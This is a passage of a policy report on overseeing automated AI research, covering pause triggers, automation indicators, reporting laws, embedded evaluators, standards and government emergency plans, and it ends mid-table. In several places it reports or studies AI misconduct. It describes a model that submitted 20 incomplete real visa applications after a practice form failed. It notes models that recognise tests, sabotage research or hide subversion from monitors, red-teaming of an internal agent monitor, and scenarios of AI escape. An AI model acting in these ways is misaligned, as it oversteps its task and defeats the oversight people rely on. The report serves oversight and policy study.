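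Companies can address this by making their promises conditional, but the conditions for pausing may never be met, and each company could cite the others as a reason not to stop. Anthropic's February policy removed the duty to pause when Anthropic lacked a significant lead. If American companies are usually within a few months of one another, as Amodei believes, no company may ever have a lead large enough to require a pause. OpenAI's 2025 framework also allowed the company to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

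### Why developers want flexibility

Amodei argues that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and everyone would lose its benefits. He would rather slow down, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. He also thinks a leading company can improve the whole industry by adopting good practices that competitors then copy to attract staff and customers. On this view, Anthropic could lose the lead that makes its example influential if it paused early.

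Fixed triggers can also become scientifically outdated. Companies wrote their first thresholds before anyone had built the models concerned, and some of the early tests proved too easy or measured the wrong thing. A company that followed an obsolete rule might stop a harmless project while missing a danger it had not foreseen when it wrote the rule. If promises had to be precise, companies might also decide to make none, since each would carry a risk of public embarrassment or a lawsuit.

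These are good reasons to allow revisions, but they don't require unlimited discretion. A company could commit to a minimum response and leave the methods open. For example, it could promise to stop using a new model for capabilities research within 24 hours of the model crossing a threshold, then let its security team decide which controls to add before restarting. It could also let itself strengthen the rule immediately but require a 90-day wait before weakening it. Both periods are illustrative. Rules like these would let the company apply what it learns without letting it remove a safeguard on the day it needs one.

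Competition gives a company the most reason to refuse a long pause and the least reason to delay security, because protecting a model from theft helps the company that owns it and makes it harder for a rival to catch up. A company that delays such protection because of competition therefore needs a better explanation than one that refuses to halt all development for a year.

### A checklist for judging a trigger

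- **Measure:** Two informed people should be able to apply the threshold to the same data and reach the same answer. It should state the baseline, the period and whether it measures individual productivity, AI's contribution or total progress.
- **Confidence:** The company should say how sure it must be before acting. If the evidence is missing or a test has saturated, it should have a default response that does not assume the model is safe.
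- **Coverage:** The test must include models that exist only inside the company, and the company must run it before using a new model widely for research.
- **Warning time:** The trigger must come early enough for the response to work. A safeguard that takes two years to build needs a much earlier signpost than one that staff can switch on in a day.
- **Action:** The commitment should say exactly what will stop or change, how soon, and for which models. "Improve safeguards" is too weak unless the company specifies them.
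- **Judge:** Someone with access to the evidence and no financial interest in the result should be able to say publicly that the company has crossed the threshold.
- **Restart:** The company should set the conditions for resuming work before it pauses, and someone else should be able to check that it has met them.
- **Revision:** The company should publish every change, with its reasons and the result under the old rule. Weakening a threshold should take longer than strengthening it.
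- **Competitors:** Any exception for competition should say how large a lead counts, who measures it, and which safeguards will remain in place even if a rival ignores them.

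## Obtaining the information: reporting, inspection and standards

A government can act on a trigger only if it learns that a company has reached it. When a company releases a model, outsiders learn a good deal about it without the company's help, because customers report faults, researchers run tests and competitors look for weaknesses. Outsiders cannot examine a model that is used only inside the company, as Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*.

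Automated AI research begins in that hidden stage. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) describes companies using their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the public heard of it. The internal version can also be more dangerous than the public one. Companies often give researchers a "helpful-only" version that complies with any request, and may let it edit code, start training runs and direct other AI systems. Even a thorough test of the public model would miss those abilities.

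In July 2025, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, brought together people from AI companies, government and universities to discuss automated AI research. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026) reports that the participants disagreed about how likely an intelligence explosion was but broadly agreed that one was possible. They also thought it could begin in secret, with few visible effects until the new systems started operating outside the company.

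### What to measure

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes the most detailed list of indicators, with 14 in all. The data are meant to help governments estimate whether an explosion is likely, notice when one starts, and judge whether people still control the research.

| Indicator | What it could reveal | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on AI research tests | How much of the work AI systems could do | Test tasks are tidier than real research, and models may have seen the answers in training |
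| People, AI systems and mixed teams doing the same tasks | Whether people still improve the results | The gap depends on the people's skill and the choice of tasks |
| Staged sabotage attempts | The share that the company's monitoring catches | An AI system told to misbehave may act differently from one that does so unprompted |
| Tests for unwanted aims or cheating | How closely people need to watch the systems | Models may recognise a test and behave better |
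| Computing power needed to reach a fixed score | How fast algorithms and data are improving | Larger training runs can cause part of the gain |
| Staff surveys | Which tasks and teams are speeding up | People misjudge their own productivity |
| AI's part in major decisions | Whether people still choose the direction of research | Staff may play down AI's role to protect their reputations |
| How researchers spend their time | A shift from doing research to checking AI's work | A change in company priorities can look the same |
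| Faults in AI-generated work | Whether human review is keeping up | Companies define faults differently and miss subtle ones |
| Attempts by AI systems to subvert research | Whether the systems need closer control | Systems that hide their behaviour well lower the count |
| Number and performance of researchers | Whether fewer people can do the same work | Headcount may stay high until AI can do the last human tasks |
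| Division of computing power | Whether more of it goes to internal AI agents | Changes in customer demand also alter the division |
| Computing power's share of research spending | Whether machines are replacing labour | Chip prices and larger training runs also raise it |
| List of actions AI may take without approval | How much authority AI systems have | Actual practice may differ from the written rules |

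Companies already record their research spending, headcount and use of computing power, so these figures are the easiest to collect, but they are hard to interpret. Suppose a company spends $2 billion on computing power and $1 billion on researchers, so computing power makes up 67% of the total. If chip prices double and nothing else changes, that share rises to 80% even though automation has not increased.

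Faults in AI-generated work are harder to count, but a government can learn more about safety from them. Suppose reviewers can check 500 code changes a week, and 2% of all changes contain a serious fault. If the company produces 1,000 changes a week, about 10 faulty ones escape review. If AI raises output to 4,000 and the company hires no more reviewers, about 70 escape, even though the fault rate is still 2%. If the company reported only that rate, the government would not see the increase.

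Toner and colleagues add several indicators, including the gap between a company's best internal model and its best public one. Another is whether researchers keep finding new work that AI can't do, in which case people may remain essential even as AI takes over their old tasks. A third is how quickly AI systems advance from engineering to running experiments, then to proposing ideas and finally to setting strategy. When their report came out in January 2026, they knew of no benchmark for proposing ideas or setting strategy, so a government might see little evidence about either until shortly before full automation.

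To estimate r, the number that determines whether research progress is self-reinforcing, economists need to know how each company divides its research spending among people, computing power for experiments and computing power to run AI researchers. Chan and colleagues want companies to report that division. These reports would replace some of the guesswork in existing estimates, including Whitfill and Wu's.

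### How companies could distort the figures

Companies would collect most of this information themselves, and Chan, Padarath and colleagues warn that companies might understate how much they have automated to avoid government intervention. A company seeking investment has a motive to overstate it. A regulator could therefore compare what a company reports in confidence with what it tells investors, and ask the company to explain any difference.

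A company could also change a figure without lying. Suppose AI systems complete 26 of 100 research tasks unaided. If the company splits each of those 26 tasks into three smaller ones, the AI share rises to 78 of 152, or 51%. Merging those tasks instead would lower the share. Moving researchers to a contractor would lower the headcount, and labelling AI agents' work as "evaluation" would hide how much computing power they use for research.

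Even an accurate figure for how much research is automated can give little warning of a speedup. While people still do 10% of the work, research can speed up at most tenfold, but the limit rises to 100-fold when they do only 1%. The rise from 90% to 99% automation could therefore matter more than the whole rise from zero to 90%, even though it would look small on a chart.

Most of the indicators also measure automation that has already happened. Test scores can give earlier notice, because a system usually gains an ability before a company relies on it, but the delay is hard to predict. Preparations that take a long time would therefore have to start based on test results, with the company's operating data as a later check.

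More data may not end the argument about an intelligence explosion. At the CSET workshop, people who expected fast progress treated each remaining weakness in AI as a temporary problem with tools. Those who expected a plateau thought AI was automating only the easy tasks and would soon run into the hard ones. A steady rise in automation would fit both views. To make the data more useful, each side could write down in advance which result would change its mind, for example a year in which AI did twice as much of the research but capabilities improved no faster.

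### What the law requires

California, New York and the European Union have rules relevant to the internal use of advanced AI. Kwon and Casper compared them as they stood in January 2026.

| Rules | Dates | What they require for internal use | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Signed 29 September 2025; in force since 1 January 2026 | A published risk framework covering internal use; confidential summaries of risk assessments every quarter; reports of serious incidents within 15 days | Independent checks; registration of developers |
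| New York, RAISE Act | Signed December 2025; in force from 1 January 2027 | Similar frameworks and quarterly summaries; reports of serious incidents within 72 hours; registration every two years | Independent checks; protection for whistleblowers |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Code published 10 July 2025; duties for general-purpose models since 2 August 2025 | Under the code, risk assessment throughout a model's life and reports of serious incidents | Detailed reports on models that stay inside the company |

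The two state laws have nearly identical provisions on internal use. A large developer must review its risk assessments before it uses a new model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines that word. "Extensively" could refer to how many people use the model, how much computing power it uses or how much the company relies on its results. A model can also move from experiment to everyday tool so gradually that nobody can say when its extensive use began.

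A company could file a quarterly summary, start using a model the next day, improve it for six weeks and use it to help build a successor, all before the next summary is due. That next summary would give officials the company's conclusions without the test data behind them. Both states require a report within 24 hours when an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, but rapid progress that harms nobody does not count as an incident.

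It is disputed whether the EU's AI Act covers internal use. Kwon and Casper think it mostly does. The Act applies when a company puts an AI system into service, which includes supplying it for the company's "own use". It exempts systems built solely for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper do not think this exemption extends to AI that speeds up the development of commercial models. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) treats the question as open and sets out arguments on both sides.

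For general-purpose models, the dispute is partly about recital 97, one of the explanatory notes at the start of the Act. It treats a model as on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. It exempts some models that companies use only for internal processes, but adds that models with "systemic risk", which include the most powerful ones, should always be subject to the relevant duties. Toner and colleagues note that the Act may also not reach internal use outside the EU. Leading American companies do much of their research in the United States, so this may matter more than the wording of the recital.

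The code of practice gives companies a way to show that they meet the Act's duties for general-purpose models. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined. Companies that sign must update their reports when a model's abilities change materially, but they largely decide what counts as material. A company could treat each of ten successive 5% improvements as minor, although together they improve the model by 63%.

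Regulators may also not know which companies to question. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in September 2025, would let the Department of Energy demand code, training data and the models themselves. But its ban on deploying a model without complying would apply only when the model was released outside the company. A developer that used its best system only internally could ignore the law for years before anyone noticed.

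New York's register partly solves this problem, because officials will at least know which companies the law covers. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, proposes regulating developers according to their total spending on AI research or computing power. A government can usually estimate these totals without knowing what models a company has. The rules could then cover everything the company does, including how it protects secret algorithms and guards against sabotage by its own staff.

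None of these laws requires a company to report how much of its AI research is done by AI systems. A developer could obey both state laws without disclosing that this share had doubled within six months. Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to consider requiring every leading company to report standard indicators, and paying outside organisations to measure them. They also suggest independent tests before a company uses a new system internally. The strictest duties would apply to companies whose systems are at the frontier of AI research or pass a set level of research ability.

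Strict reporting duties can lead companies to share less information. Some participants at the CSET workshop with government experience thought AI companies were already willing to share information informally. A legal duty might lead companies to send every answer through their lawyers, and the required figures might soon be out of date. This is a good argument for keeping the duties short and easy to revise, but a weak one for relying on goodwill, because a company has the most reason to stop sharing information when its research suddenly accelerates.

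Employees can fill some of the gaps. California protects employees who report certain dangers if they are responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents. An engineer who only trains models may not be covered, although engineers might be the first to see research speed up. Most other whistleblower laws concern illegal conduct, and an intelligence explosion would not necessarily break any law.

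### Dean Ball's case for private verification

Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the White House in 2025, opposes imposing safety standards on AI companies for now. In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional in February 2026, he argues that officials don't know enough to write standards that would improve on what the companies already do, and that such standards might well make safety worse. He also argues that better AI will change which safeguards are possible. He thinks letting companies set their own rules is the best available option, as long as somebody checks that they follow them.

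Ball wants a system, modelled on financial audits, in which private organisations verify AI companies' claims under federal oversight. A law that made Walmart publish its income would be of little use if nobody could check the number. In the US, private firms check companies' accounts, a private body writes the accounting standards, and a federal agency oversees that body. Ball's system would not need a new law, since an insurer could refuse to cover a company that failed the checks.

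No such body existed when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model under SB 53, in February 2026. Within a day, a campaign group, the Midas Project, accused the company of breaking its own safety policy and therefore the law. People argued about the accusation online because nobody had the standing to settle it.

Ball estimates that audits cost public companies less than 0.1% of revenue on average. At that rate, an AI company with revenue of $50 billion would pay up to $50 million a year. Large companies usually pay a much smaller share, but even a tenth of that would fund a bigger team than the two and a half people METR had for its work at Anthropic. Ball acknowledges that the industry might capture its verifiers, that high fees might keep out new companies, and that checks might become a formality. He discloses that he advises a verification institute and has a small stake in an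 AI insurance company.

His proposal would catch companies that break their promises, but a company that promised too little could still pass, for example if it had set no threshold for automated research and was audited only against its own thresholds. The proposal therefore works best alongside a legal minimum for the subjects a company's policy must cover and the figures the company must record. Chan and colleagues would also accept private auditors, so the main disagreement is over whether the government should decide what those auditors examine.

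### Embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators work inside an AI company and can ask for the underlying data, while outside reviewers who read a finished report depend on what the company chose to include. On 12 September 2026, Amodei called for embedded evaluators at AI companies and committed Anthropic to accepting them. The news agency ANI reported that Altman pledged OpenAI would do the same.

The main published results since then have come from temporary projects. METR's work at Anthropic had begun a month before Amodei's announcement. At OpenAI, one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. An outsider who only read OpenAI's description of the system could not have told the company about those weaknesses. But three weeks of access in October doesn't let outsiders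 check what happened afterward.

An earlier pilot covered more companies. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. METR stated that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise. Competing developers can therefore give the same outsider sensitive access at the same time. But the pilot was about AI agents with unwanted aims, and a rival would gain more from details of how a company speeds up its research.

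#### Nuclear plants

Chan and colleagues name the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission as one model. Since the late 1970s, it has stationed inspectors at nuclear power plants, normally at least two per site. They can walk through the plant, watch the staff at work and check records without waiting for the operator to report a problem. The commission limits how long inspectors stay at one plant so that they don't grow too close to its staff. It can also order a reactor to shut down.

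Resident inspectors can still miss a serious danger. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The damage had built up over several years while inspectors worked at the site. An AI evaluator would have a harder job because nobody knows what rate of automated research is safe, whereas engineers know how thick a reactor lid should be.

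#### Banks

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the US, keeps teams of examiners at the largest of these banks. The banks pay for this through compulsory fees, but they can't choose their examiners or withhold the fees after a bad report. Examiners see confidential information, and most of their findings stay secret so that a warning doesn't start a run on the bank.

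In 2012, JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on trades made in London. A Senate investigation found that the bank had withheld information about the trading, and that federal examiners had failed to follow up when some regular reports stopped arriving. AI evaluators would also need a rule for missing reports. If a company stops supplying an indicator, the evaluators could tell the government within days and assume that the missing figure is bad until the company provides it.

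Both kinds of inspector have legal powers that today's AI evaluators lack. A bank can't make its examiners leave, but an AI company can end a voluntary arrangement or limit what evaluators see. The September commitments would resemble bank supervision only if evaluators stayed permanently, could see any relevant data, and could warn a government without the company's consent.

### Access, secrecy and independence

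A detailed account of how a company accelerated its research could help others do the same. Anthropic redacted METR's report partly for this reason. Such secrecy can serve the public as well as the company, because the published evidence could show a less careful developer which research tasks to automate first and so start the race that the evaluators hoped to prevent.

A government needs to know that progress has doubled, how sure the evaluators are, and whether safeguards are keeping up, but it rarely needs to know which change to the training code made the difference. Toner and colleagues suggest giving details to the government and more general information to the public.

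Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that governments could combine confidential figures into industry-wide totals. This works poorly for a small industry. If only two companies report, each can subtract its own figure from the total and learn the other's exactly. With five companies, each learns only the combined figure for the other four. Publishing a range, or waiting three months, would hide more, but the delay would make the public warning less useful.

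Confidential data needs protection inside the government too, because an agency that held the research secrets of every leading developer would be an attractive target for spies. Evaluators could reduce that danger by examining the data on the company's own computers and taking away only their conclusions. The company would then control the evidence, so the evaluators would need a way to prove later what they had seen. One option would be a sealed copy that neither side could alter or open alone.

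Evaluators who have access may still lack independence. Even an unpaid evaluator such as METR has a reason to avoid offending a company whose permission it needs. Under a system modelled on bank supervision, every large developer could pay a compulsory fee into a common fund, and a public body could assign the evaluators. Rules could also bar evaluators from owning shares in the company or joining its staff for a year or two afterwards. However, the field has few experts, and these rules could exclude some of the best candidates because they already have ties to a developer.

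A government could also misuse its access by passing one company's secrets to a favored competitor, or by using inspections to punish a company for political reasons. A law can limit this by stating what evaluators may look for, who may see the results, and how a company can appeal.

### What standards bodies do

Evaluators at different companies need common definitions. If one company counts a task as automated even when a person approved the plan, and another only when nobody intervened, their figures are not comparable. Standards bodies routinely write such definitions, and three of them matter most here.

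The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal AI testing centre, is part of NIST, which also issued the post-quantum standards. It publishes guidance and works with companies under voluntary agreements, but can't order them to do anything. In February 2026, it began an initiative on standards for AI agents, mainly to make them secure and interoperable. The initiative covers agents that carry out AI research, but not how much they speed it up. In August, the Institute for Progress was still urging CAISI to write guidelines on managing rapid gains in AI capabilities.

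The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have a joint committee on AI in which national standards bodies vote. Its best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, describes how an organisation should manage the AI it builds or uses. A company could apply it to internal research systems, and an auditor could then check whether the company had assigned responsibilities and assessed risks. The standard doesn't specify how to measure automation or how much of it is dangerous.

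In Europe, CEN and CENELEC have a joint committee that writes standards to support the AI Act. If the European Commission accepts such a standard, the law presumes that a company following it meets the matching legal requirements. The committee works mainly on high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and medical devices, not on AI companies' internal research. None of the three bodies appears to have published a standard for measuring or overseeing automated AI research.

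Standards bodies also work slowly. The standards for post-quantum cryptography took eight years, and ISO says a standard usually takes about three years from first proposal to publication. Experts write a draft, committees revise it, and national bodies comment and vote, sometimes more than once. This gives small countries and companies a say and catches mistakes, which is why governments and businesses trust the result.

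A rule on automated research could be delayed if it had to wait for a finished standard, as happened with the EU's rules for high-risk AI. In 2023 the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards for high-risk AI by April 2025, but the standards were not ready in time. Partly for that reason, the EU later postponed its main rules for high-risk AI from August 2026 to December 2027.

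AI can change a great deal in three years. The Institute for Progress cites a trend in which the length of software tasks that AI can complete doubles about every seven months, while Anthropic has estimated a doubling time of about four months.

| Time to write the standard | Growth if task length doubles every 7 months | Growth if it doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.8-fold | 2.8-fold |
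| 12 months | 3.3-fold | 8-fold |
| 36 months | 35-fold | 512-fold |

Neither trend is likely to continue exactly, and a system that handles tasks 35 times as long is not 35 times as useful. But a committee that started work on an ordinary standard in December 2026 would finish in late 2029, after the dates by which many forecasters expect full automation of AI research. Even its first draft would probably describe tests that models had mastered long before.

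### Faster ways to set common rules

An interim code can fill the gap while a formal standard is still in progress, as the EU's code of practice did for general-purpose models. Independent experts started drafting it in autumn 2024, with comments from about 1,000 participants, and finished in July 2025. They missed the legal deadline by two months but took only about a quarter of the usual time for an ISO standard. The drawback of this speed was that the experts left companies to decide matters such as which risks are acceptable. An interim code for automated research could be much narrower, with perhaps five indicators, a definition of each, and a duty to report them every month.

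ISO and the European bodies also publish documents that are quicker to produce, need less agreement than a full standard, and expire after a few years unless renewed. These documents would suit definitions that experts expect to revise, but they carry less authority, so a government that wanted companies to follow one would have to refer to it in a law or a contract.

Scheduled reviews can keep a standard from becoming obsolete. ISO normally reviews its standards at least every five years, which would be far too slow here. A committee could separate the parts that change slowly, such as who must report and how long they must keep records, from a technical annex listing the current tests. A small group could then update the annex every six months without reopening the rest. The standard should also state what happens if the group misses a review or if models master all the tests. Otherwise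 a company could keep passing an obsolete test and claim to meet the standard.

Governments can also agree on a test before they agree on a threshold. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion may want to restrict research when AI completes 40% of research tasks unaided, while a sceptic may prefer 90% or no limit. They can still agree on what counts as a task, what counts as help from a person, and who grades the work. Companies could then start reporting immediately, and the data would show whether 40% or 90% was a sensible threshold. Without an agreed test, officials would have to settle both the test and the threshold during a crisis, when every company would know which definition favoured it.

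The test must be precise enough to support the decision. Suppose evaluators choose 200 research tasks at random and find that AI completed 26% of them unaided. The margin of error is about six percentage points, so a rise to 30% the next quarter might be due to chance. They would need about 1,850 tasks to reduce the margin to two points. AI systems could grade most of them cheaply while people check a random sample, but the evaluators should not rely only on graders built by the company under review.

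Publishing a test in advance gives companies time to train their models for it. Evaluators can publish the method and a few examples, keep most of the tasks secret, and replace some of the secret tasks before each round. A random sample of the company's real work is harder to prepare for. But that work changes as AI takes over the easier tasks, so evaluators would also need a fixed set of tasks to tell whether results improved because the AI got better or because the work got easier.

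## Preparing government emergency plans and exercises

An evaluator who finds that a company's AI research has suddenly sped up needs to know whom to call in government, and the person who answers needs to know what to do. If nobody has settled this beforehand, officials may spend the first days arguing about which department is responsible. Chan and colleagues want governments to write emergency plans for several kinds of extreme AI progress, including progress that causes upheaval in the job market, instability between states or a loss of human control over AI systems.

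A usable plan answers six questions:

- Who receives the warning, and who takes over if that person is away?
- Who decides how to respond?
- Which law lets that person act?
- What can they order, and would it work?
- When does the order expire?
- How can the courts and the legislature stop it sooner?

Governments have answered most emergency planning questions for floods and epidemics. A jump in the speed of AI research is harder to plan for because it harms nobody at first, while emergency laws usually require damage or an imminent threat of it. The available orders may also be too broad. Closing a data centre would stop the research, but also every other service that runs there. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest that officials work out with AI companies and data centre operators how to pause particular research workloads.

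A pause works only while the AI systems stay on machines that their developer controls. RAND still considers it an open question which safeguards, if any, could constrain a superintelligent system. In 2025, RAND researcher Michael Vermeer examined three last resorts against an escaped AI system: shutting down the internet worldwide, destroying electronics with nuclear explosions high above the Earth, and sending other AI systems to hunt it. All three had serious drawbacks and might not work, so an emergency plan is most useful before an escape.

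### The United States

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, is mainly about prevention. The administration now uses "super intelligence" for all AI, so the Accord is not limited to systems that outperform people. The law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), describes four layers of protection that each company sets up: internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor, and a board committee that receives reports from the team and the auditor. The Accord is voluntary, one page long, and states only that turning these steps into law may make sense "over time".

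Companies choose their own auditors and methods. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord does not create a government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The controls focus on cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that enter computer systems without permission, so a company could pass an audit of them even if its research had tripled in speed.

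The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October, is closer to an emergency body. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with three other senior officials. Under its charter, quoted in The Standard's *White House AI task force will prevent 'overregulation'*, the Force must "develop plans for responding to SI-enabled threats to our society" while preventing overregulation. It must also recommend ways to improve the government's response "under existing authorities". Its report is due after 120 days, around the start of February 2027. By early December, the Force did not appear to have published a plan for a sudden acceleration of AI research.

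The administration has made more progress on warnings, after an incident at Anthropic. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how a model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications over several months. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that the administration responded by telling AI companies they must disclose such incidents.

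The legal basis of that instruction is unclear. The Force called disclosure a national security obligation, but *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) notes that the Force's statement mentioned no penalty for companies that don't disclose. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the Force's charter proposes examining whether the law should require AI companies to report breaches, which suggests that the law doesn't already clearly require it.

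At its first meeting, on 15 October, the Force agreed to develop ways for companies to give the government early warning of "breaches, hacks, jailbreaks, and other issues", according to a White House account in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. Hoefer reports that the task went to Emil Michael, a senior defence official, and that the next day three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents. A rise in research speed could count as one of the "other issues", but a company that wanted to keep quiet could easily argue that nothing had gone wrong. Warnings could also come late, because even a duty to report immediately has no effect until the company notices the problem. The model submitted its first visa application in May, and Anthropic told the State Department in October.

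It is also unclear who could order a company to stop. Senator Mark Warner complained in MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force* that nobody yet knew what authority Clayton's new role would have. The president could declare a national emergency, which gives access to more than a hundred powers in other laws, but Congress wrote none of them for AI research. The best known covers threats that come largely from abroad, and an American company's own research does not obviously qualify. In 2023, President Biden used the Defense Production Act to make developers report on their most powerful models, but requiring reports is a much weaker power than ordering a company to stop, and Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025.

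A company could challenge a stretched reading of these laws in court. In April 1952, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled 55 days later that he had no power to do so. That was very quick for a court, but if the pace of AI progress had tripled, 55 days would bring more progress than five months did before. A government that relied on an untested power could lose the case after the critical period, or an early injunction could stop it from using the power during that period.

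Two other federal bodies have narrower jobs. In October, the Justice Department set up a task force to coordinate its investigations and prosecutions involving AI. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* predicts that it will focus on misuse and the protection of American technology. Speeding up research is not a crime, so a case of rapid self-improvement might give the task force nothing to prosecute. In the defence act for fiscal year 2026, Congress ordered the Pentagon to create a steering committee on advanced AI, including artificial general intelligence. The committee deals with how the armed forces should adopt and oversee the technology, not with emergencies at civilian companies.

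Congress may fill some of the gaps after Democrats take control of both houses in January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a new cross-party group in the House that plans to act as a rapid-response body when AI systems malfunction, using its members' contacts to find out what happened. A revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, would add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement. A business leaders' group wants the government to have authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. If "deployment" means public release, that authority would not cover a model that a company uses only for its own research.

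| Question | US position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Who receives the warning? | Michael is designing a process for incidents |
| Who decides? | Probably the president, since the Force coordinates and advises |
| Which law? | "Existing authorities", none of them written for AI research |
| What can they order? | Little beyond the companies' voluntary controls, unless a court accepts a broad reading of an older law |
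| When does it expire? | A national emergency lasts a year, and the president can renew it |
| Who can stop it? | Courts, or Congress if it can overcome a veto |

States may also respond to an AI emergency. In November, California published recommendations for AI laws that include ways for the state to respond to emergencies, according to *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026). Several leading developers have their headquarters in California, so a federal plan needs to settle whether the state or federal government would direct the response.

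### The United Kingdom, the European Union and China

Britain's general emergency law, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, addresses the last two questions unusually well. It lets ministers make temporary regulations with almost the force of an act of Parliament. These lapse after seven days unless both houses approve them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones. Courts can strike down any of these regulations.

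But ministers can use the Act only if an emergency has happened or is about to happen, and if existing laws are not enough. The emergency must threaten serious damage to people's welfare, the environment or national security. A measurement showing that AI research had tripled in speed might not meet that test until someone could say what damage would follow. An intelligence explosion would also fit poorly into the government's risk planning, because it would develop over months. The 2023 National Risk Register treated AI mainly as a "chronic" risk, one that builds up over years, and kept its detailed assessments for sudden events such as floods and cyberattacks.

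The European Union has a more specific procedure. Under the AI Act, a panel of independent scientists can send a "qualified alert" about a general-purpose model to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The Commission can then evaluate the model, ask its developer to reduce the danger or take the model off the market, and impose fines, which the EU's Court of Justice can review. The code of practice names loss of control as one of four dangers that its signatories must assess. But taking a model off the market does little about a system that its developer never sold, and responsibility for civil emergencies stays mostly with the member states.

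China's revised national emergency plan, from February 2025, mentions AI safety along with older dangers such as epidemics and cyberattacks. It leaves the detailed steps to separate plans for each kind of emergency. Another official document, the *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* from September 2025, discusses the danger that people lose control of AI. Chinese officials could probably find a legal power to stop a company more easily than American officials could. They would also face much weaker checks from courts and the legislature, so they could issue an order quickly, but a mistaken order could be hard to challenge.

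### What exercises have found

Officials can find some faults in a plan by rehearsing it. In June 2024, the federal cybersecurity agency CISA ran the US government's first exercise on an AI security incident, with AI companies taking part, and it ran a second in September. CISA used the results to help write a guide to sharing information about such incidents, which it published in January 2025. Both exercises concerned cybersecurity, where agencies already had procedures to adapt.

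Chan and colleagues want governments to run war games that simulate an intelligence explosion, and cite three existing series as examples. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* series, players take the roles of the president's senior national security advisers. One scenario begins with cyberattacks that kill people in the United States, and the players don't know at first whether a hostile state, a criminal group or an AI system is responsible. Their preferred response depended heavily on who or what was behind the attacks. They had familiar ways to respond to a state, such as threats and retaliation, but few prepared options against an AI system that nobody was directing. An emergency plan therefore needs some actions that make sense before anyone knows the cause, such as isolating damaged networks.

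*Intelligence Rising* covers a longer period. Players run governments and AI companies over several simulated years, choosing policies and research investments, while facilitators work out the results. In 2024, the facilitators published lessons from 43 games. Good outcomes nearly always required cooperation between players who had strong reasons to compete. Players often reached international agreements but had trouble making them last. Weak cybersecurity could decide who led the AI race.

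In the AI Futures Project's tabletop game, described earlier, someone also plays the AI systems. This is useful because a plan that looks sensible to the people who wrote it may fail once another player looks for a way around it. But the AI player can only guess how a real system would behave, and someone playing a clever villain may make it more hostile or capable than the evidence supports.

Games are a good way to find missing roles and slow decisions. A team may discover that nobody in the room can reach the data centre operator at night, or that two departments each expect the other to draft the order. An observer can measure the time from the first call to a decision. If that takes nine days in an exercise, when everybody has cleared their diary, it will probably take longer in a real emergency.

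A game can't show how likely an outcome is. If three out of 20 games end in war, that does not mean the chance of war is 15%. The designers chose the starting point, the players know that nobody will die, and the same sort of people usually take part. Even if the games were 20 independent samples of the real future, the chance of war could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 38%.

Organisers can make exercises more useful by varying the ending. In some runs, the warning should turn out to be false, or the acceleration should fade after a few months. Officials who have only practised for an intelligence explosion may come to assume that every alarm is real. Organisers also need to record who must fix each problem they find, and by when. In 2019, a US federal exercise for a flu pandemic exposed confusion over which agency was in charge, and the same confusion returned when COVID-19 arrived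 a few months later.

### One warning, from the first day to the first year

An embedded evaluator at a leading American company might report that the company's pace of progress has tripled in a year. If the estimate is about as precise as METR's figure for Anthropic, the true multiple could plausibly be anywhere from two to four and a half. The emergency plan should already state what happens after such a report.

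| Deadline | Action due | If the report proves wrong |
|---|---|---|
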